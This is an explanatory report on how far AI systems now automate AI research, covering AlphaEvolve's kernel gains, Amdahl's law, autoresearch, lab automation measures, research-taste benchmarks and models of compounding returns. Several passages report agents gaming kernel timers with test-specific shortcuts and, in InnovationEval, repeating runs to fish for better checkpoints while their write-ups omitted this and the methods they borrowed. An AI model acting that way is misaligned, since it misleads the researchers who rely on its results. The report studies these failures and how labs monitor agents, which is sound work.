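AlphaEvolve sped up training mainly by improving a kernel that multiplies matrices. Chips multiply large matrices in smaller tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and what else the kernel has to do. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks the size, timing each candidate on TPUs, Google's AI chips. It used half of a collection of matrix shapes from real use for the search and the other half to test the result. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one experts had written, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

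AlphaEvolve also improved Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept another job, even if most of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a formula a few lines long for ranking the available machines, and measurements after deployment showed that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. In a third case, AlphaEvolve made the attention kernel of a heavily used model 32% faster, which speeds up the model's answers to users but not its training.

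In the first two cases, the search could not cause incorrect results, because tile size does not change what the kernel computes and the Borg formula only ranks machines that can already run the job. The attention code was riskier because AlphaEvolve edited it directly. The evaluator compared each candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

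### Why a 23% faster kernel saves only 1%

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, relates the speed-up of one part of a job to the speed-up of the whole. If a part takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times faster, then

$$\frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{old}}} = (1 - p) + \frac{p}{s}$$

The time saved is therefore p(1 − 1/s). Google reported a saving of 1% with s = 1.23, which gives the kernel's share of training time:

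$$p = \frac{0.01}{1 - 1/1.23} \approx 0.053$$

So the kernel took about 5% of the training time. The figure is rough because Google rounded the 1%, and the 23% is an average over many matrix shapes. Working on this kernel alone could therefore cut training time by at most about 5%.

| Kernel speed-up | Training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times | 1.0% |
| 2 times | 2.7% |
| 10 times | 4.8% |
| Kernel takes no time at all | 5.3% |

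Repeating the same improvement also saves less each time, because the kernel takes up a shrinking share of the training time. A second 23% speed-up would save about 0.8% of the remaining training time, and a third about 0.7%. The law applies to organisations as well. Anthropic found that when Claude began producing more code, human code review became a new bottleneck.

Amdahl's law also shows how much of a job a speed-up must have affected, at minimum. Google DeepMind's May 2026 progress report *AlphaEvolve* says that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The changes must therefore have affected code that took at least half of the training time. Klarna's training code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's, which Google's specialists had already tuned. Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers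 in July 2026, so more companies can now look for similar speed-ups (Beyer, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

### Room for improvement

Kernel searches that end with equally good code can have very different speed-ups, because the speed-up also depends on how slow the starting code was. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026), agents wrote kernels for a new AI chip. The three starting kernels took 4.6, 14.0 and 21.3 times as many clock cycles as the chip would need at its peak rate. The final ones took 1.11 to 1.25 times as many. The average speed-up was 9.3-fold, but further work could make any of the final kernels at most 25% faster.

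In *CAKE* (2026), agents made one kernel for NVIDIA's B200 chip 1.27 times faster on average over four matrix shapes, but slower on one of them. A follow-up search fixed the slowdown and raised the average speedup to 1.33 times. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that agents at Meta made production workloads 1.5 to 2 times faster and cut development time from weeks to hours.

A search can also stall because the model can't generate any more useful ideas. The agent in *SIA* (2026) can change both its harness and its model's weights. On a kernel used in predicting protein structures, harness changes levelled off at 1.14 times the starting speed. After the system trained the model on the task, the kernel reached 14.02 times the starting speed. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the training came on top of the harness changes, but the kernel could clearly still be made much faster when the first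 search stalled.

These agents can also game the timer, as the AIDE² agents did in the previous section. The case study's record of progress excludes three submissions whose shortcuts depended on the test inputs. The kernel agent in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project to train DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips, cannot edit the test that checks its kernels' accuracy, but a kernel could still exploit the particular inputs in the test.

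### Anthropic's speed test

In Anthropic's repeated test, described in the first section, Claude speeds up a small training program. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. By Amdahl's law, a 52-fold speed-up is possible only if Claude's changes affect at least 98% of the program's running time. It would be hard to improve that much of a production system that engineers had already tuned.

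Anthropic therefore treats comparisons between models, and with a person, as more meaningful than the speedup multiples. Even those comparisons become less informative as the code approaches the limit of how fast it can run. On what appears to be the same test, Claude Mythos 5 reached a 69.61-fold speedup in June, according to Data Science Dojo. The score had risen by 34% in two months, whereas at the earlier pace it would have risen by about 70%. The models may be improving more slowly at this task, or the program may have little room left for further speedup.

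The figure for a skilled person, a fourfold speedup in four to eight hours, is also only a starting point, because Anthropic does not say how far a person could get in a month. Other evidence suggests that the test covers a narrow part of the work. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the model much less capable than its own researchers and engineers.

### Searching for training recipes

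People kept setting records in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. In that time, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Changes that needed little originality, such as adopting a new library or adjusting a setting, and adaptations of known ideas that took some expertise together made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas multiplied that speed-up by about 1.5.

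Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, though recent human records were similar. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone else noticing. It is unclear how much the human partners did, or how many attempts failed before each success. Agents may also have seen many of the tricks in their training data, which could inflate scores on Anthropic's test as well.

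In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a much simpler system than AlphaEvolve. As adlrocha describes in *Auto-research*, a person writes a file of instructions about what to explore. An agent then edits the training script, trains a small model for exactly five minutes, and measures how well it predicts unseen text. The agent keeps the change if the result improves and otherwise undoes it. It can run about 100 experiments a night. The fixed time limit makes very different changes comparable, but it favours those that help early in training and on the particular machine in use.

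Karpathy ran agents for two days on nanochat, his small open-source language model. They found about 20 improvements, which cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). Some fixed oversights in the existing code, such as a missing scaling factor. Karpathy's own changes had earlier cut the time by 9% in one week, from 3.04 hours to 2.76, according to nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard*. By those figures, the agents were faster than an expert, but not dramatically so, and they started with code that was already better than his had been.

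Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) tested on a larger scale whether agents could find new ideas. Agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on a version of the speedrun that allows changes only to the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and related settings. In two weeks they made about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The best result needed 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990, and relied heavily on methods that people had published during the contest. When the instructions required each idea to be new, the agents did not improve on the baseline.

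Prime Intellect attributes part of this to poor judgment. The agents sometimes dropped a promising optimiser without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, and they rarely tested whether removing an earlier addition would help. Claude also kept stopping to ask for directions despite instructions to continue, and staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. The company calls its setup rough and the results a lower bound on what agents can do.

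Efficiency gains on a small model also don't always carry over to a large one. Muon, an optimiser that first appeared in the speedrun, later helped train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, but many other tricks probably work only at small scale. METR cites research which found that the biggest efficiency gains come from ideas whose benefits grow with scale. Such ideas are hard to find with five-minute trials.

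### Designing chips

Engineers have also used AlphaEvolve on the TPU itself. They gave it an arithmetic circuit described in the hardware language Verilog and asked for a version that needed less area and power. The circuit was already highly optimised, but AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and the TPU's designers confirmed that the result was correct. However, the software that turns Verilog into physical circuits found the same saving independently, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway.

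A year later, Google DeepMind said it regularly used AlphaEvolve to help design the next TPU. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, said that one proposed circuit was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the chip. The company did not say how much area or power this saved, and the circuit may be the same one as in 2025.

Google has used AI for longer in another part of chip design, deciding where to place large blocks such as memory. In 2021 its researchers published a reinforcement learning method for this, later named AlphaChip, and the company used its layouts in several generations of TPU. Researchers dispute whether it beats conventional software. Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2023 that older methods often did as well or better. Google replied that Kahng's team had skipped the pretraining that the method depends on. Layouts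 are harder to judge than kernels, because the quick scores that guide the search only approximate how the finished chip will perform.

### Which gains come back

Most of the gains in this section are one-time savings, and several cannot be recursive because they never benefit the system that produced them.

| Gain | Does it return to its source? | Delay | Can it be repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster Gemini kernel | Yes, when Google trains the next Gemini | Months | Less each time on the same kernel |
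| Better data-centre scheduling | Partly, since all of Google's work shares the capacity | Short | The saving continues but does not grow |
| Improved TPU circuit | Yes, once the new chips run Gemini | Probably years | Not on the same circuit |
| Faster program in Anthropic's test | No, the program trains only a small test model | | Less as the program nears its limit |
| Autoresearch on nanochat | No, a model at GPT-2's level cannot do the research | | Less as oversights run out |

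The gains that return to Gemini are small. If training received a proportional share of the recovered capacity, the faster kernel and better scheduling together would let Google do about 1.7% more training with the same machines. METR cites two analyses that estimate that the computation needed to train a model like GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 each year since 2019. At that rate, ordinary progress saves about 1% a week. Novikov and colleagues themselves described the gains as moderate.

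The saving in engineers' time may matter more, because every new chip and every change in a model's design calls for new kernels, while no kernel can keep getting 23% faster. Tuning the Gemini kernel used to take several months of expert work by their account, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the original announcement. AlphaEvolve did it in days. The three-day port of Claude to AMD chips, described in the first section, saved time in the same way. Such savings let a laboratory use new hardware sooner, which is valuable when computing power limits how much research it can do.

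Novikov and colleagues also suggest the more direct route of training the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve finds, though in 2025 this was still a proposal. AlphaEvolve gets better results from a model than the model produces by itself, so its successful programs could serve as training examples, as the filtered answers do in STaR. The next model would then start with some of the skill that its predecessor needed a long search to reach, and AlphaEvolve would run on the new model.

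## How much of AI research AI now does

Making training code faster is a small part of AI research and one of the easiest to score. Researchers also choose questions, design experiments, write and run new code, interpret the results and review one another's work. By late 2026, agents at the leading laboratories took some part in nearly all of these tasks and did most of the coding.

| Activity | What agents do | What people still do |
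|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Very little | Set priorities and decide what to drop |
| Designing experiments | Propose next steps on a problem that someone has set | Choose the problem and often the approach |
| Writing code | Most of it | Say what they want and review the result |
| Running experiments | Watch runs and fix many failures | Step in when agents get stuck, and decide what to scale up |
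| Interpreting results | Much of the first analysis | Decide which results to trust |
| Reviewing | Read every proposed code change at Anthropic | Review code too, and look into the most serious warnings |

Most of the figures come from the laboratories themselves. The figures measure different things, such as lines of code, hours of agent time and staff opinions, so a large figure on one measure can be consistent with a small figure on another.

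### Lines of code

In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts the merged lines it can trace to Claude, which leaves out scripts and experimental code that nobody merges. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when that code is included. Some of the untraced lines come from other automatic tools, so people typed less than the remaining 20%.

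The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years in which the figure had hardly changed. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An agent that writes 400 lines where a person would have written 100 raises the count without getting more done.

Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have taken on. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes did not save the company four years of work.

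The company judges the quality of Claude's code partly by what its staff think. Many of them considered it worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though not everyone agreed. A Claude model also judges whether each coding session succeeded without corrections from the user. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. In one of these sessions, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when the work would normally take two or three days. A session still counts as a success if it contains a mistake that neither the engineer nor the judge noticed.

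### How much faster people work

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on even without AI, so it excluded extra work like the 800 fixes. But nobody on these teams had recently worked without AI long enough to know how much they would have produced, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

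METR's best-known trial, from 2025, showed how wrong such estimates can be. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had cut the time they needed by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when they had worked only 0.84 times as fast with it, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. With the same error, an estimated fourfold speedup would really be about 2.7-fold. This is only an illustration, since the tools of early 2025 were much weaker and nobody knows whether the error has grown or shrunk since.

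Official risk assessments have also used surveys. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Its reviewers thought the report's survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk. They objected to its sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. They also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

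A better measurement needs a comparison group, and by late 2026 it is hard to find researchers willing to work without AI. People also choose different tasks when they have a better model, so their output before and after is hard to compare. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided both problems by giving everyone the same task and varying only the model. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

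This is the speed-up from one model to a later one, and the gain over no AI at all could be much larger. But the participants were optimising code against a clock, which is the kind of work agents do best. Researchers who spend half their week deciding what to try would gain less.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By this definition, people still provide most of the judgement, because they have to define the tasks well. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

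OpenAI also reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. It counted every eight hours of agent running time as one workday, so agents ran for about 25 hours per human workday. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. The ratio measures only running time, so a poor agent that keeps retrying raises it as much as a good one. It therefore doesn't show that agents did three-quarters of the research, although they accounted for about that share of the total hours.

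Spending has grown similarly. At the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day in August, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day by November. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices. The company counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

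The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported in November that agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Within that average, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Some of the gap is probably because an agent checking a training run can compare the logs with what a healthy run looks like, while inference code has to be both correct and fast on many chips at once.

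OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 76% aren't directly comparable because the two companies count different things. Anthropic uses a model to judge whole sessions, in which an engineer may have given the agent many instructions. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to decide which tasks succeeded, and its September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. A rate can rise because the agents have improved or because people have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, and it can fall when people trust the agents with harder work.

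In the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who has to check on an agent twice during a six-hour job still saves most of the day. But a success rate counts the job as the agent's success even if a person supplied the idea that made it work.

Outside coding, the shift is easiest to see in running experiments. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers used agents much more to monitor training runs and get technical help, and they posted fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for support. Active experimenters each ran more experiments in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company's stock of chips also grew a lot over that time, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents.

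*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a follow-up OpenAI published in November, treats lines of code, experiments and an index called OpenAI ECI as research outputs. The abbreviation matches the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score. An index of this kind measures how capable models are, so like the scores in Anthropic's speed test, it would rise even if people had done all the work. To read a rise as self-improvement, an outsider would need to know which tests go into the index and how OpenAI weights them, and would have to separate the contribution of agents from that of more computing power and staff.

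### An index for a whole laboratory

Anthropic has tried to measure automation across all of its research and development. In September it announced that Claude "leads" 26% of this work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, AI plays no part in a task. At higher levels, it assists people, then collaborates with them, then leads. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. At the highest level, AI works with no human involvement. In August, more than 90% of the work Anthropic measured was at the collaboration level or above, but none was at the highest level.

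The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic produced these numbers. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

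Claude rated its own share of the work, and another copy checked the evidence. Even an unbiased rater could overestimate Claude's part, because written records show an agent's contribution in full, including every command it ran, but leave out the informal conversations in which researchers decide what is worth doing. This problem is more likely than the one in the second section, where training a self-judging model to give high ratings inflated its scores. Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained its rater that way. Having people rate a random sample of the same tasks would help to show whether Claude's ratings are too high.

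The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months also needs careful interpretation, because the share of tasks above a threshold can change quickly when many tasks are close to it. Suppose that Claude did 70% of a typical task in February and 85% in August, with a person doing the rest. If the threshold between collaborating and leading were 80%, the index would go from near 0% to near 100%, though Claude's contribution had grown by only about a fifth. The index alone therefore doesn't show whether Claude's contribution rose steadily or suddenly. The real change was probably larger than in this example, since other measures rose steeply over the same period.

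Google DeepMind has described its use of AI in less detail. Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of its latest models and the pace of their release. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems help the company's researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next models. Agents also control part of the computing power used to develop Gemini, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

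The evidence for a faster pace is Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. But these were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a laboratory can derive several such variants from one development effort. Kavukcuoglu said that people would keep oversight of the loop, and he did not claim that it runs without them.

### Whole projects

Agents that can do a large part of each research activity may still be unable to complete a whole project reliably. If a project has six steps and an agent gets each one right 85% of the time, it gets all six right only about 38% of the time (0.85⁶). The success rate can be higher if the agent notices its mistakes and goes back to fix them, and may be lower if it builds on them. At a laboratory, a person usually catches the failures between steps.

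InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, removes that person. An agent has to invent a new post-training technique that beats a strong existing one, and Epoch AI compares its gain with that of a technique from a recent human paper the agent has never seen. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of the self-distillation described in the second section, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results, from Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

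Neither came close to SDPO's gain. Sol achieved 35% of it by a generous count, but its method made training much slower. The figure was 15% when compared at similar training times and counting only the legitimate part of Sol's improvement. Even that seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents nevertheless presented their work as a success. When they could not make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results, which makes a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will on average be about 1.2 points above the true value, and the best of ten about 1.5. While working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.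 The write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier methods the agents had drawn on.

Access to the SDPO paper helped the agents less than one would expect. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out during the study, and their training data had probably included the paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the method, without saying so, but still fell short of the paper's result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it did not match the result either. The agents therefore struggled partly with carrying out an idea, the part of research where the laboratories report the most progress.

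One paper is limited evidence about automated research. The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because it measures them against a published technique that worked. A fair human baseline would include the many researchers who used as much compute on ideas that failed. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents will soon do research without people, and the misleading write-ups would be a problem even if the agents had better ideas.

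*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a narrower task and more attempts at it. The agents searched Hugging Face, a public site for models and datasets, for training data that would improve a small language model in mathematics, code, science, medicine and finance at the same time. In each of five rounds, an agent chose data, fine-tuned the model, saw its scores and revised a set of written principles for the next round. The final scores came from separate test questions that the agent never saw.

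| Agent | Model behind it | Average change from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | +2.3 points |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.6 points |
| CheetahClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.3 points |

These figures are averages over three base models and five subjects, for the version that scored best on the questions the agents could see. About three-quarters of Claude Code's gain came from one base model, Ministral 3, and mostly from medicine and code. The base model often did not end its answers, so part of the largest improvement, in medicine, came from the agent removing an obstacle, as with the weight edits in the second section.

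More rounds did not reliably help. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, performance peaked before the final round. By that round, Claude Code's average gain had shrunk from 2.3 points to about 1.0, and mathematics scores had fallen below their starting point on all three base models. People who train models know this trade-off well, and much of their skill is in adding one ability without losing another.

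Wang and colleagues also ran one model in several harnesses, and the average gain ranged from 0.2 to 4.3 points, a wider spread than among the three agents in the table. An agent may therefore do poorly on a research test because of its harness, and the laboratories' own harnesses are probably better than those outsiders use.

### Research judgement

Research taste includes the ability to pick questions worth asking, choose informative experiments and recognise a dead end. Anthropic regards it as the main advantage people still have. One employee described the division of labour in May as "humans have ideas", with models carrying them out much faster than before.

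To test models' judgement, Anthropic used real sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unproductive direction. It gave various Claude models the session up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, in 51% of comparisons, and the step from Mythos Preview in 64% in April 2026.

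These percentages do not mean that Claude's judgement is now better than researchers'. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. In the same test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

The two results can be combined to ask when it would pay to let the model choose. If a share *w* of moments are of the kind where the researcher chooses well, the model's step is better in a proportion

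$$0.64\,(1-w) + 0.20\,w$$

of all cases. This exceeds one half only if *w* is below about 32%. A researcher would have to go wrong at more than two-thirds of such moments before the model's choice was usually the better one. The calculation treats all wins as equal, though. A detour can waste a week, so a model that only warned of the worst ones would be useful long before it chose better on average.

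The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure, because the models were tested on the same moments. It amounts to about 17 more wins out of 129, which is probably more than luck, but not by much. The rise also depends on the judge's predictions of where the proposed steps would have led, since nobody carried them out. A later model may write proposals that sound more convincing to another Claude.

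*TasteVal*, an October benchmark, avoids this problem by running the experiments. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight unpublished research problems of the kind that frontier laboratories work on. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, does the implementation. It can continue for up to 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of real time. Skill is measured by how little computing a model needs:

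$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing an expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{computing the model needs to reach it}}$$

The expert in this formula is the best of the two or more people, from a group of 24, who tried each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3. If an expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach some score, Opus 5.5 would need about nine. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1. A run also cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human attempt.

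The trend depends on the measure. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The models' final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both can be true if progress slows as an experimenter approaches the best achievable result. The last few points then take a great deal of computing, so a model that scores slightly higher appears to save a large amount. Which measure matters more depends on whether a laboratory is short of chips or good results.

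Two differences help explain Opus 5.5's success here despite the failures in InnovationEval. Opus 5.5 did not take part in InnovationEval's first round. TasteVal also provides the problem, a reliable coder and a score to aim for, while in InnovationEval the agent has to come up with a new technique, then build and test it alone.

Neither test requires a model to decide which problem deserves attention. Some evidence on this comes from political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading scholar. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to come up with better questions. AI research could differ, since a question about training methods is easier to settle than one about politics. High-level planning makes up only a small part of OpenAI's use of agents, which is consistent with models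 being weaker at choosing questions than at designing studies. But that may be partly because researchers enjoy choosing their own questions and don't want to delegate the choice.

### Review becomes the bottleneck

When agents write code, people don't automatically need less time to check it. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a day and can carefully review 1,500. If agents raise the output to 8,000 lines, the team falls behind by 6,500 lines every day. It can let the code wait, review it less carefully, or have an AI review it too. OpenAI expects the same problem throughout research, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up a growing share of people's time.

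Anthropic first met the problem in code review and automated part of it. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. When the company ran this reviewer on its past code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, because skilled engineers had written that code and missed those bugs. The test is weaker evidence about code that Claude writes, because an author and a reviewer that are versions of the same model may well share blind spots. The reviewer does have some, since it would have missed the other two-thirds of the bugs.

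Research results are harder to review than code. A reviewer can run a program, but may have to repeat the training to check a claim that a new training method works. Owen and Bye concluded from the inflated write-ups in InnovationEval that a person would need to check all of an agent's research carefully, which undercuts the reason for using an agent. Reading the write-ups would not have been enough, because their descriptions of the methods were detailed and mostly accurate, and the problem was what they left out.

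Deciding what to do with good results also takes time. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Experiments that are easy to run make this worse, since each success gives the people who set priorities another decision to make.

The same pressure applies to monitoring the agents. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, according to IT之家, and a monitor that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People read only the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, and this process doesn't show them any transcripts the monitor failed to flag.

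## The mathematics of whether gains compound

When AI systems take over part of AI research, progress speeds up for a while. Whether it keeps speeding up depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI. But researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found such diminishing returns in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers.

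### A model of research that gets harder

Most studies of this question use a model from the economics of innovation. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a laboratory gets from a fixed stock of chips. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally capable model. Let R be the research input, such as the number of researchers. Efficiency then grows at the rate

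$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta}$$

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate that a fixed team can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

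A laboratory that relies on people has to keep hiring to keep efficiency growing at a constant rate. Each doubling of its research input produces λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r.

If AI does all the research, the workforce grows without any hiring. Suppose every copy of the model does the same amount of research. Doubling S then doubles R, and putting S in place of R gives

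$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so the growth rate rises with every improvement. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, and if r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at a steady pace.

If λ is 1, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last when β = 0.8, and about 1.19 times as long when β = 1.25.

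| Doubling | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 2nd | 10.4 months | 14.3 months |
| 3rd | 9.1 months | 17.0 months |
| 4th | 7.9 months | 20.2 months |
| 5th | 6.9 months | 24.0 months |
| All five | 46 months | 87 months |

If the pattern for β = 0.8 continued, the doublings would become so short that infinitely many would fit into 93 months. That can't happen, because every task needs some computation and chips have a maximum speed. As software approaches such limits, r has to fall below 1. Nobody knows how far away the limits are. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson see no reason to expect the limits to lie just above the first systems that can automate AI research. Training those systems will probably take far more computation than a human brain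 uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

With β = 1.25, progress slows but never stops, and it can still be fast if it starts fast. In one of Forethought's examples, r = 0.7 and full automation has cut the time for the first doubling of efficiency to one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency rises about 30-fold within a year.

### Estimates of r

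Historical data can provide an estimate of r, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Forethought collected several such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three subfields of AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a rougher calculation for language models, using an estimate that training efficiency triples every year. Staff and computing for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.

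| Field | Central estimate of r | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Forethought |
| Language models, with computing counted as an input | about 1 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Forethought |
| Three subfields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Forethought |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Forethought |
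| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Forethought |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Forethought |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% range for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4, and only one of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals lies entirely above 1.

The data are also indirect, because Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting the people who had published papers in a field. If outsiders also contributed, and their numbers grew faster, then research input grew faster than the count and r is lower than the estimate.

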